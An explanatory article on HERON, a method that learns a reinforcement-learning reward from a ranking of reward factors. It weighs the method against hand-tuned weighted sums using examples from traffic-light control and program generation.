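# Learning a Reward Function from a Human Ranking of Reward Factors

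## Rewards built from several factors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The reward is easy to define for a board game, because the rules determine who wins. It is harder to define for a traffic light, because drivers and city engineers care about several measurable factors, such as queues, waiting and hard braking, while the training algorithm takes in a single number. There is more than one way to combine the factors into that number. In a method proposed in 2023, a person only ranks the factors by importance, and a learning algorithm works out the reward from the ranking.

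### Agent, policy and return

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic set-up as an agent that makes decisions and an environment that those decisions affect. At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of the situation, the state $s_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

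*IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) studies traffic-light control at a crossing of two roads with one set of lights. The environment is the crossing and its traffic. The state includes the number of halted cars on each lane, the total number of cars, how long they have waited, and which road currently has green. The action is either to keep the current setting of the lights or to switch to the next one. A policy is a rule that chooses between these two actions in any traffic situation.

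When the agent runs the traffic lights for ten minutes, the record of every state and action is called a trajectory, usually written $\tau$. Different policies produce different trajectories, and even the same policy produces different ones on different mornings because the traffic varies.

After each action the agent also receives a reward $r_t$. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, which can mean accepting a poor reward now. Switching the lights, for instance, costs a few seconds of yellow during which nobody gains anything, and the benefit comes later, when the queue on the other road starts to drain. The total is the return. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, write it for a junction in the standard form,

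$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another has about 35% of its weight. Since traffic is partly random, no policy can guarantee a particular return, and the agent maximises the expected return: the average over all the trajectories that its policy might produce.

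### The six factors of a junction

So far the reward $r_t$ has simply arrived from somewhere. In a real application a designer has to say where it comes from, and no instrument at a crossing measures "good traffic". Sensors and simulators deliver separate quantities, each of which describes one side of the agent's behaviour. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback*, call such a quantity a reward factor; other papers say "feedback signal". For the junction, Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization*, used six, which they totalled over intervals of five seconds:

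| Reward factor | How to measure it | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Vehicles moving slower than 0.1 m/s, over all incoming lanes | low |
| Waiting time | Minutes since a vehicle last moved faster than 0.1 m/s; average for each lane, then the sum over lanes | low |
| Delay | For each lane, 1 minus the ratio of average speed to the speed limit; then the sum over lanes | low |
| Emergency stops | Vehicles that have lost more than 4.5 m/s of speed within one second | low |
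| Light changes | Number of times the lights switch | low |
| Cars passed | Vehicles that get through the junction | high |

The definition of each factor affects the reward. Waiting time, for example, resets to zero whenever a car moves. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a car that stands for 15 seconds, drives for 15 and stands again for 30 has a waiting time of 15 seconds, then zero, then 30, although it has stood for 45 seconds in total. Designers also choose which factors to include. Wei and colleagues also used six, but they included the total travel time of the cars that got through and left out emergency stops.

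The reward combines six factors partly because any one of them can miss something obvious. In an example from Wei and colleagues, cars come only from the north and south, and only in the first 80 seconds of every two minutes. One policy gives them green for 80 seconds and red for the remaining 40. Another gives them the same 80 seconds of green, then changes the lights every ten seconds while the road is empty. No car waits under either policy, so a reward based only on waiting gives both the same score, although Wei and colleagues clearly prefer the first. A count of light changes distinguishes the two, but it would fail as a reward by itself, because an agent would score best by never changing the lights, leaving cars on one of the two roads waiting forever.

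One factor is sometimes enough. Zheng and colleagues used only queue length, and proved that in a simplified model of a junction a shorter average queue means a shorter average travel time. Most problems can't be reduced to one factor in this way. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, where the operator wants to generate power, keep farmers supplied with water and avoid floods. Storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of a flood, and measuring the water level can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

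### From several numbers to one

Suppose two trajectories from the junction agree on four of the six factors. The first has a total of 40 for queue length and 30 for waiting time, and the second has 50 and 10. Which trajectory is better depends on how much more queueing a person would accept in exchange for less waiting. If one trajectory were better on both factors, it would be the better choice whatever the person's priorities.

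Lists of numbers are only partially ordered, so for some pairs, neither list is better. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy by moving it towards higher expected return, which requires returns that can always be ranked. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally sets out the solution, a utility function that turns the whole list into one number so that any two policies can be compared. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs this trade-off between factors to be chosen before training, but some multi-objective algorithms postpone the choice. They compute a set of policies, each the best for some trade-off, and a person picks one afterwards.

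The usual utility function is a weighted sum. Write $z^i_t$ for the reading of factor $i$ at step $t$, and the reward for the junction becomes

$$r_t = w_1 z^1_t + w_2 z^2_t + \dots + w_6 z^6_t .$$

The weights $w_i$ are fixed numbers, negative for factors that should stay low. Zhang and colleagues computed their traffic reward in this way. Each weight reflects how much its factor matters and also converts units, since the six factors come in cars, minutes, ratios and counts.

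The weights determine which of the two trajectories above ranks higher. The four factors on which they agree don't affect the order, so they are left out here. If queue length has weight $-1$ and waiting time has weight $-0.2$, the first trajectory scores $-40 - 6 = -46$ and the second scores $-50 - 2 = -52$, so the first ranks higher. If the weight on waiting time is $-1$ instead, the scores are $-70$ and $-60$, so the second ranks higher. The trajectories tie at $-55$ when the weight on waiting time is $-0.5$.

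Designers have a technical reason to use a linear weighted sum. Adding up the weighted rewards of every step gives the same result as totalling each factor over the whole trajectory and then weighting the totals. The agent can therefore receive its reward step by step, as ordinary algorithms require, and still maximise the intended combination. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that a linear weighted sum turns a problem with many objectives into an equivalent problem with one. Other utility functions lack this property. Suppose the city wants total waiting time in each hour to stay below some limit and does not care by how much. Whether waiting exceeds the limit depends on all the steps together, so no fixed penalty per minute of waiting can express this requirement.

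### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Nobody has to write the reward function down as a formula. An algorithm can also learn it from examples, and the result is a reward model: a function $R_\phi(s,a)$, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. To score a trajectory, one adds up the outputs over its steps,

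$$R_\phi(\tau) = \sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\tau} R_\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

The examples in question are pairs of trajectories, each with a label for the better of the two. A label contains no score and says nothing about how much better the winner was. To get from labels to numbers, the algorithm needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one goes back to a statistical paper on paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two totals:

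$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(R_\phi(\tau_1)-R_\phi(\tau_2))\big)} .$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and as the gap widens the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. An unlikely label is therefore always possible, which is useful when the labels come from people, who make mistakes and disagree.

Fitting the model means choosing $\phi$ so that the observed labels come out as probable as possible. In practice the algorithm minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model accounts for the data. If $\tau_w$ is the winner of a pair and $\tau_u$ the loser, the loss is

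$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log P(\tau_w \succ \tau_u)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs in the data.

Suppose that during training the reward model gives the first trajectory a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ that the first is preferred. If the first is labeled as preferred, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the second is, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, about four times as large. In both cases, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the preferred trajectory's total and lower the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high probability therefore have little further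 effect. After many thousands of these adjustments the totals settle, and the reward model can replace the hand-written formula. The agent then trains on the model's output as it would on any other reward.

The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so comparisons can't determine the reward function's zero point. Adding 100 to both totals, for example, leaves every probability unchanged. The labels do indicate which behaviour is better, and how consistently one kind beats another indicates how large the gap is.

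The Bradley-Terry model, in the form above, also assumes that only the reward within each recorded clip counts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge this way. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. Most people would prefer the second clip, even though the first car has not yet lost any reward. They propose a different formula that accounts for where each clip starts and ends.

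A reward model can be a weighted sum of factors. Fitting such a model to comparisons means finding the weights from data, and some earlier researchers learned linear rewards of this kind. A neural network can represent more complicated rewards but is harder to interpret.

### What should the human supply?

Whatever form the reward takes, its preferences have to come from a person, and there are three main ways to provide them. A designer can hand-set numerical weights that turn the factors directly into a reward. People can compare pairs of trajectories and say which is better, and an algorithm then fits a reward model to their answers. Or a person can rank the factors by importance, without giving numbers, and a fixed rule then uses the ranking to label the pairs of trajectories that train the reward model.

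The third answer is the most recent. Alexander Bukharin, Yixiao Li, Pengcheng He, Weizhu Chen and Tuo Zhao, of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Microsoft, posted it in September 2023 as HERON, a loose abbreviation of "hierarchical preference-based reinforcement learning". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a revised version by four of the five original authors, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

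The idea of ranking objectives by priority is much older. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it, within reinforcement learning, to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998. In that tradition the order is lexicographic, meaning that the first objective decides between two policies unless they tie on it, then the second decides, and so on. The ranking is used there to compare policies directly. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues claimed as new the use of such a ranking in reward design, where it produces the comparisons from which a reward model learns.

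## The case for ranking the factors and learning the reward

A person's part in HERON can end once they have ranked the reward factors. The algorithm then records trajectories from some policy, labels pairs of them by applying the ranking, fits a reward model to the labels, and trains a policy with the reward model. The new policy can supply the trajectories for another round.

HERON borrows two steps from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fitting a reward model to comparisons of trajectories and training a policy on that model. It differs mainly in labelling the comparisons with a rule instead of having people make them.

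### From a ranking to a label

The first round needs a policy before there is a learned reward to train it with. Bukharin and colleagues say this policy can imitate recordings of an expert, be trained on a hand-written reward, or act at random. Writing a reward by hand requires some of the work that HERON is supposed to save. They had no good starting policy for the traffic lights, so they began with random decisions.

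The algorithm takes segments of the recorded trajectories and adds up each factor over the steps of a segment:

$$Z_i(\tau)=\sum_{t\in\tau} z^i_t ,$$

where $z^i_t$ is again the reading of factor $i$ at step $t$.

A queue of four cars that lasts for ten steps, for example, gives a total of 40. Next comes the comparison. Let $l$ be a factor's place in the ranking, with $l=1$ for the most important. For two segments $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the rule takes the difference between their totals on that factor, $d_l=Z_l(\tau_1)-Z_l(\tau_2)$, and compares it with the factor's margin $\delta_l$:

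$$\text{result}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_l>\delta_l\\ 2 & \text{if } d_l<-\delta_l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A result of 1 means $\tau_1$ wins, and 2 means $\tau_2$ wins. A result of 0 is a tie, so the algorithm applies the same rule to the next factor in the ranking. This sequence of tests is the comparison tree. The rule treats higher totals as better, so a factor that should stay low, such as queue length, needs a minus sign.

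Suppose a city ranks queue length first, waiting time second and the junction's other four factors below them. Segment A has a queue total of 40 and a waiting total of 300 minutes. Segment B has a queue total of 44 and a waiting total of 180 minutes. The margins are 10 for queues and 60 minutes for waiting.

The queue totals differ by 4, which is within the margin of 10, so the segments tie on queue length. The waiting totals differ by 120, which is more than the margin of 60, and B's is lower, so B wins and the label is 2. The algorithm stops there without comparing the other four factors, so B would still win if its cars had made twenty emergency stops and A's had made none.

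If B's queue total had been 55 instead of 44, the difference of 15 would have exceeded the margin. A would then have won on queues alone, regardless of B's two hours of saved waiting.

Some pairs tie on every factor, and the algorithm discards them. Bukharin and colleagues also tried keeping the ties and found that it made a negligible difference to training. Little is lost by discarding them, because labels take almost no effort to produce. A thousand segments form 499,500 pairs, and the rule can label all of them without asking the person who gave the ranking anything more.

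### What the margin does

Without a margin, the comparison tree would be strictly lexicographic, and the lower factors would hardly ever matter. Two stretches of traffic almost never have exactly the same total waiting time, so if waiting time came first, it would decide almost every pair. The margin prevents this by treating small differences as ties. If the margin is very wide, the top factor decides only the pairs that differ greatly on it, and the second factor decides most of the others.

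A designer can use the margin to add knowledge of the problem, but in their own experiments Bukharin and colleagues set it to one standard deviation of the factor's totals over the collected data, a measure of how far those totals typically lie from their average. They report that values from zero to two standard deviations worked well.

If a factor's totals follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen segments lie within one standard deviation of each other about 52% of the time, so under this default the top factor decides about 48% of pairs. If the factors are also independent of one another, the second decides about 25%, the third about 13%, and 2% of pairs tie on all six.

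Real factors are neither bell-shaped nor independent. In the traffic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues found that each level of the tree decided a relatively similar proportion of the pairs, and they take this to confirm that the default works. It does confirm that every factor gets used, but it doesn't show whether the resulting labels match what the person wanted. In the first version of the paper, they add that correlated factors can leave a level with few pairs to decide. Queue length and the number of cars passed tend to move together, so a pair that ties on one will often tie on the other.

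The default margin of one standard deviation works differently for factors that take only a few values. One factor in the 2023 experiments on writing computer programs was whether a program passes all its tests, scored 1 or 0. The standard deviation of such a factor can never exceed 0.5, so a program that passes always beats one that fails, and the margin has no effect. On a five-point scale, small changes in the data can have a large effect. If the standard deviation is 0.9, a one-point difference decides the pair, but if it is 1.1, every pair that differs by one point is tied and goes to the next factor.

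### From labels to a reward

The reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as it would from a person's answers. Segment B won the earlier comparison with segment A. If the model gives B a total reward 1 higher than A's, the loss on this pair is about 0.31, as in the earlier example. If B's total is 3 higher, the formula gives B a 95% chance of winning, and the loss falls to about 0.05.

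The reward model takes the state and the action as its inputs, and the factors are not among them unless the state includes them. The model has to learn which situations and actions lead to winning segments. This is useful in practice because the agent receives a reward at every step, even though the rule was applied only to whole segments. However, the model can reward only what its inputs indicate. If nothing in the state or the action shows how hard cars are braking, the model cannot learn to penalise emergency stops, wherever they are in the ranking.

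B would also have won with a waiting total of 230 instead of 180, and a win on the most important factor produces the same label as a win on the least important. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that future work could treat the level of the tree as a measure of strength, so that a win on a more important factor would count as a stronger preference.

Unlike a human judge, the rule always gives the same answer to the same question. The sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore have to come from how segments fare against many different opponents. As Bukharin and colleagues put it in 2023, the model gives higher rewards to trajectories that win more often. (With margins, the winners can even form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no reward function can reproduce all three results.)

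The two published versions of the method differ in one detail of the fit: the 2023 version computes a segment's total reward as the plain sum of the model's outputs, while the 2025 version first multiplies each output by $\gamma^t$, so that later steps count for less. Both use plain sums for the factor totals. With $\gamma=0.9$, the fiftieth step of a segment has about half a percent of the first step's weight in the model's total, but equal weight in the label. If two segments differ only near the end, the model can fit the label only by giving those last steps very large rewards. The mismatch shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1 or the segments get shorter.

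A neural network can also use knowledge from earlier training. For the programming experiments, Bukharin and colleagues built the reward model from a 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5, a language model for program code. They chose a smaller model than the one they were training as the agent because large reward models tend to overfit, fitting their training examples too closely and doing poorly on new ones.

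### Why the loop repeats

A reward model learns about the kinds of behaviour in its training data. Traffic lights that change at random produce long queues nearly all the time, so a model trained only on random behaviour learns to compare long queues with even longer ones. Once the agent improves, the queues get short, and the model has to judge small differences between them without having been trained on any examples.

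Bukharin and colleagues observed this directly when they tracked how often the reward model matched the rule's labels during training. The accuracy fell sharply at step 1,000, where the behaviour switched from random to that of a trained policy. Their remedy is to repeat the loop. The current policy produces new segments, the rule labels them with the same ranking, and the reward model is trained further on the new labels. No person has to label the new segments, so each round mainly requires computing time for the reward model.

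How often to update the reward model depends on the task. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, they updated it every 400 steps. For traffic lights, they updated it less often as training went on, at intervals of $100\cdot 1.3^{t}$ steps, where they define $t$ as the current time step. By that definition, the interval would be longer than the entire 9,000-step training run by the eighteenth step. Presumably they used $t$ to count the updates instead, which gives about a dozen updates in the run.

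The programming experiments had no such loop. The starting policy had already learned from expert-written programs, so its output was a reasonable sample from the beginning. The agent wrote 20 programs for each training problem, the reward model scored them, and the agent trained on that fixed set.

### Training without a separate reward model

The 2025 version includes a variant that skips the reward model and uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy directly from comparisons. DPO suits problems in which the agent sees a situation and responds once, as when a language model answers a prompt. It is a poor fit for controlling a traffic light, because each switch changes the traffic present at the next decision.

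Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_u$ the losing one. DPO compares the policy $\pi$ in training with the policy $\pi_0$ from which it started, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with one substitution. In place of an answer's reward stands the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the start, times a constant $\beta$. Bukharin and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$. If training has doubled the probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing one, the expression in the large brackets is about 0.14 and the loss is about 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

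They applied this variant to HelpSteer, a public collection of prompts and answers in which each answer is scored from 0 to 4 on five factors. They ranked correctness first, then helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The comparison tree used the scores to choose the better answer in each pair, and DPO trained the language model on those preferences. The variant avoids the computation a reward model requires, but it leaves the designer without a separate reward function to inspect or to use for training another agent.

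### Scaling the reward by a power of alpha

After learning the reward for one task, writing programs, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied it by $\alpha^{F(\tau)}$, where $\alpha$ is a number the designer tunes and $F(\tau)$ depends on how well the program did. Raising $\alpha$ widens the gap between the rewards of the best and worst programs. They tried values of 1, 2 and 3 for $\alpha$, where 1 leaves the reward unchanged.

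The definition of $F$ changed between versions. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues defined it as the average level of the comparison tree at which the segment wins. This makes sense only if the levels are numbered from the bottom, but in the comparison rule they are numbered from 1 at the top. With that numbering, a segment that usually wins on the most important factor has an $F$ near 1, and one that wins only on the third factor has an $F$ of 3. With $\alpha=3$, the multipliers would be about 3 and 27, so the scaling would favour wins on the less important factor.

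By March 2024, Bukharin and colleagues had replaced this with a fixed table. $F$ is 3 for a program that passes all its tests, 2 for one that runs but fails a test, and 1 for one that produces an error. With $\alpha=2$, the multipliers are 8, 4 and 2. The 2025 version keeps the table in its main text, but an appendix still gives the older definition.

The newer definition puts the outcomes in the right order, but scaling can still reverse that order if the learned rewards are negative. Comparisons do not determine a reward function's zero point, and the effect of multiplication depends on where zero is. Suppose the model gives a passing program a reward of $-1$ and a crashing program $-2$. Scaling with $\alpha=2$ changes these to $-8$ and $-4$, so the crashing program ranks higher. If the model had instead learned 2 and 1, which fits the comparisons equally well, the scaled rewards would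 be 16 and 2. The scaling is safe only if the learned rewards are kept positive, which the formula does not ensure.

It also brings back numbers that a designer has to choose. The usual hand-written reward for this task, from the CodeRL system, gives 1 to a program that passes every test, $-0.3$ to one that fails a test, $-0.6$ to one that crashes while running and $-1$ to one that does not compile. A table of 3, 2 and 1 with a tuned $\alpha$ is less arbitrary, but it is still partly hand-written.

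### What "weak" meant

The 2023 title contains the phrase "weak preference feedback", and the E in HERON originally came from "weak". Bukharin and colleagues explain that a ranking of factors is a weaker form of knowledge than the weights of a reward formula or a person's judgements of actual behaviour. The term follows the wider use of "weak supervision" in machine learning to mean training on partial or indirect information instead of exact answers.

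Economists use "weak preference" differently. They say a person weakly prefers A to B if the person considers A at least as good as B, which includes being indifferent. A strict preference excludes indifference. HERON's labels are strict in this sense, because each one has a winner and the algorithm discards ties. In the 2023 paper's term "weak preference elicitation," "weak" describes the information used to produce the labels.

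The March 2024 title still contained the word, but the method's name no longer did, and its E now came from "preference". The 2025 title also omits the word and replaces "weak preference feedback" with "preference design".

The claim narrowed over the same period. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues presented the ranking as a cheaper alternative to human comparisons for learning rewards in complex tasks. The abstract of the 2025 version limits the method to two situations. Either the factors have a natural order of importance, or the real reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives nothing most of the time, and less important factors can guide it in the meantime. The reward for writing programs is sparse, for example, because most early attempts fail at least one test. When the reward is sparse, the ranking is easy to start because the real reward comes first.

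### Why rank instead of weight?

The argument for HERON starts with the difficulty of choosing weights. The factors have different units and often change together. A designer who raises the penalty on queues also changes how much the agent waits and brakes, so the weights can't be set one at a time. Bukharin and colleagues add that a weighted sum may be the wrong form for the reward, in which case no weighting of the six factors would express what people want from a junction.

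Bukharin and colleagues argue that ranking factors is usually easier than giving each a number. They also argue that the comparison tree resembles how people decide, because people choosing between two options typically start with the most important consideration and turn to lesser ones only if it doesn't decide the choice. The paper cites no study for either of these psychological claims. In 2023 they also saw a benefit for people who know the task but not reinforcement learning. For example, a traffic engineer can say that queues matter more than braking without knowing how a weight of $-0.25$ would affect training.

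They also suggest that a large change in one factor may be lost when the factors are added up, while the comparison tree will detect it. Suppose the factors all have a standard deviation of 1, and segment C is better than segment D by 2 on queue length but worse by 0.9 on each of the other five. With equal weights, D scores 2.5 higher, even though the city ranked queue length first. The comparison tree ranks C higher.

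This depends heavily on which weights the designer picked. If each weight is half the one before it, starting at one half, C gains 1 point on queues and loses about 0.44 on everything else, so the weighted sum also prefers C. The example therefore counts against equal weights more than against weighted sums in general. It's also not obvious that C is the better segment, since someone who ranked queues first might still not want to do worse on five other factors to do better on queues.

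### Do the labels depend on scale?

Another argument for HERON is that its labels do not depend on the factors' magnitudes. Bukharin and colleagues point out that a change of scale during training causes two problems for a weighted sum. If traffic doubles at rush hour, queue totals may double too, and the reward suddenly becomes larger, which disturbs training in the same way as a sudden change in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network). The balance between the factors also shifts, because queues now weigh twice as much against every factor that did not double. HERON's labels are always 1 or 2, however large the factors are. The researchers tested this idea by changing the cars' speed limit halfway through training, and report that HERON performed better than a weighted sum.

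The claim is correct for a change of units. If every queue total in the data doubles, the standard deviation and the margin double too, so no label changes. For example, totals of 40 and 47 tie with a margin of 10, and totals of 80 and 94 tie with a margin of 20. If a designer had fixed the margin at 10, the second pair would no longer tie. The independence from scale therefore comes from how the default margin is computed, not from the comparison tree itself.

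Rush hour is a harder case because the change happens partway through, and the margin depends on which data are used to compute it. Suppose queue totals average 40 with a standard deviation of 10 before the change, and 80 with a standard deviation of 20 after it. If the algorithm keeps the old margin of 10, queue length decides many more pairs than before. If it computes the margin from the new data alone, queue length decides about as many pairs as before. If it pools equal amounts of old and new data, the standard deviation is about 25, higher than in either period, so queue length decides fewer of the pairs within each period. Bukharin and colleagues do not specify which data they use to compute the margin in later rounds.

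Unusual segments can have a similar effect. If 99 segments have queue totals around 45 with a standard deviation of 10, adding a single traffic jam with a total of 500 raises the standard deviation to about 46. Nearly every pair of ordinary segments then ties on queue length, so the second factor determines which one is preferred, even though the ranking of the factors hasn't changed.

Even without any jam, the margin changes as the agent learns. Queue totals might have a standard deviation of 10 under a random policy and 2 under a well-trained one. If the margin shrinks with it, a difference of 3 counts as a tie early in training but decides the pair later. There's a reasonable case for this, since finer distinctions matter more once the agent is good, but it means the same ranking stands for different trade-offs at different times, and the person who gave it doesn't control when they change.

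A designer can also remove the effect of units such as cars and minutes from a weighted sum by dividing each factor by its standard deviation before weighting it. Bukharin and colleagues normalise the factors of the weighted sum that they compare with HERON. They count the need for normalisation as a disadvantage of weighting, because it requires either complicated algorithms or several trial runs before training. HERON's default margin also needs standard deviations, but the algorithm has already collected the data for them.

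After normalisation, the two methods still differ in how they handle extreme readings. An extreme reading can make a weighted sum enormous at a single step, and the agent receives that sum as its reward. In HERON, the same reading can at most decide which member of a pair is preferred, and the reward model never has to reproduce the reading's size. A change in the environment can still affect HERON's rewards, because the reward model takes the state as input. If the state includes the number of cars in each lane, a rush hour will produce counts that were not in the model's training data.

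### The limits its authors admit

Bukharin and colleagues consider HERON most useful where several factors are available and a person can rank them, and do not offer it as a general solution. Elsewhere in the paper they write more strongly that the method applies "if and only if" the factors are available and form a hierarchy. They still tried it on simulated robots, where the factors have no clear order, and describe the results as decent.

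They also distinguish HERON from multi-objective reinforcement learning. HERON produces one policy for one ranking, not a set of policies to choose from. If the city changes its priorities, the algorithm has to relabel the data and retrain. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues suggested that a future version might learn a policy for every possible ranking, which would mean 720 policies for six factors.

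The main limitation, in their view, is that some factors may be equally important, so no ranking is right. They suggest swapping the two factors at random while labelling. If queues and waiting matter equally, the algorithm would rank queues above waiting half of the time and below it the other half. The order makes no difference for segments A and B from the example above, because they tie on queues and waiting decides either way. But if segment E wins clearly on queues and segment F wins clearly on waiting, half of the labels for such pairs will favour E and half will favour F. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives both segments the same total.

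That result is sensible for two factors of equal weight if the differences are of similar size. But the labels don't reflect the size of the differences, so E and F still get equal rewards if E's advantage is barely above the margin and F's is ten times the margin. The designer could use unequal probabilities to express that one factor matters somewhat more. If queues come first 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward for E is about 0.85 higher than for F, since $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. The designer would then be choosing a number again, and that number works much like a weight.

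Bukharin and colleagues have proposed the random swap but not tested it. In the 2025 version, they describe it as a feasible solution in the discussion, and in the appendix they list ties and a randomised tree among their ideas for future work. In 2023, they had said only that a ranking may be difficult to create in some environments, and that these might need a more complex way of comparing trajectories.

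In 2023, they stated more directly that HERON cannot be used where the factors are not sufficient to model the true reward. They expected RLHF to be the best choice in such cases, at a much higher cost, and mentioned that a person's judgement could be made the first test in the tree. In the 2025 version, they still grant that people can give a reward model more informative guidance than the factors can, but add that asking people to compare every pair is often too expensive and that it's difficult to write suitable instructions for the comparisons.

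## The case for setting the weights by hand

Bukharin and colleagues mainly compare HERON with hand-set weights, and they concede that weights are a "reasonable and cheap" choice for a designer who has some reward factors and knows something about them. A weighted sum takes one line of code and needs no comparisons or reward model. Anyone who can read that line can calculate the reward for any trajectory before training starts.

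Weights also show how much of one factor makes up for a given amount of another, which a ranking does not. If a city ranks queues above hard braking, the ranking doesn't show whether having one fewer car in the queue is worth one emergency stop or fifty.

### What the traffic weights imply

The tuned formula for the junction, which Bukharin and colleagues take from Zhang and colleagues, is

$$R = -0.5\,q - 0.5\,w - 0.5\,d - 0.25\,e - c + p ,$$

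where $q$ is queue length, $w$ waiting time, $d$ delay, $e$ emergency stops, $c$ light changes and $p$ cars passed.

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate between the two factors. In the units that Zhang and colleagues used, one more car through the junction makes up for two cars in the queue, two minutes of waiting, four emergency stops or one light change. Because these rates are visible, a traffic engineer can object to the one for emergency stops, and may well do so.

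Some of the implications take more work to find. A car passes through the junction only once, but it is counted in the queue at every reading while it waits. Over twelve readings, its contribution to queue length alone subtracts 6 points, as much as 24 emergency stops. The factors also overlap. A car that has stood alone in its lane for a minute adds 1 to the queue, 1 to the waiting time and 1 to the delay, so it subtracts 1.5 points per reading, three times the queue weight. A factor with a smaller weight can also matter more than the one with the largest penalty weight. Light changes have a weight of $-1$, but the lights can change at most once per reading, while a queue of 20 cars subtracts 10 points.

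### When one factor doubles

Suppose the city replaces its sensors with ones that count axles instead of cars, so every queue reading doubles. If the weight stays at $-0.5$, one car through the junction offsets one car in the queue instead of two. The designer has to halve the weight to $-0.25$ to restore the old trade-off, but may not notice this because training on the wrong trade-off produces no error message.

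At rush hour the readings double because twice as many cars are waiting. Bukharin and colleagues describe this as an effective change in the weights, but each waiting car still subtracts 0.5 points, and one car getting through still offsets two in the queue. Queues do make up more of the total reward, which seems reasonable when twice as many drivers are stuck. The other objection Bukharin and colleagues raise, that a sudden jump in the reward can destabilise training, still holds.

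Normalising a factor by its standard deviation changes what its weight means. If queue length has a standard deviation of 10 cars, a weight of $-0.5$ on the normalised factor subtracts 0.05 points per car. If the designer recomputes the standard deviation at rush hour and gets 20, the penalty falls to 0.025, so each car counts half as much when queues are longer. Keeping the original divisor avoids this. Bukharin and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation made a large difference in their own experiments with weighted sums.

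The work of tuning the weights also grows quickly with their number. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six weights would take a million training runs. Bukharin and colleagues avoided this search by computing all six weights from the ranking and one tuned number, though the results were still very sensitive to that number. When they reproduced PPOCoder, a rival reward for writing programs, they left out some of its factors because including them all would have needed too much tuning.

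### Four numbers for a program

The CodeRL reward for programs has no weights at all, only a value for each outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | $-1.0$ |
| Crashes while running | $-0.6$ |
| Runs but fails a test | $-0.3$ |
| Passes every test | $+1.0$ |

A ranking of the four outcomes would give their order but not the gaps between their rewards, which matter when the agent has to take risks. Suppose the agent can write a simple program that will certainly run and fail a test, or an ambitious one that will either pass every test or not compile. The ambitious program has the higher expected reward if its chance of passing is above 35%, since $0.35\times 1-0.65\times 1=-0.3$, the reward for failing a test. If failing a test were worth $+0.5$ instead, the order of outcomes would be the same, but the ambitious program would need a chance above 75%.

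The table is also coarse, because a program that fails one test out of twenty gets the same $-0.3$ as one that fails all twenty.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Being able to check weights is useful only if designers check them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the original researchers. Nine gave enough detail to compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher total.

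A designer can easily write a reward that scores crashing above staying parked by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a crash. On a ten-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gets $5-3=2$ points, and a car that stays parked gets 0.

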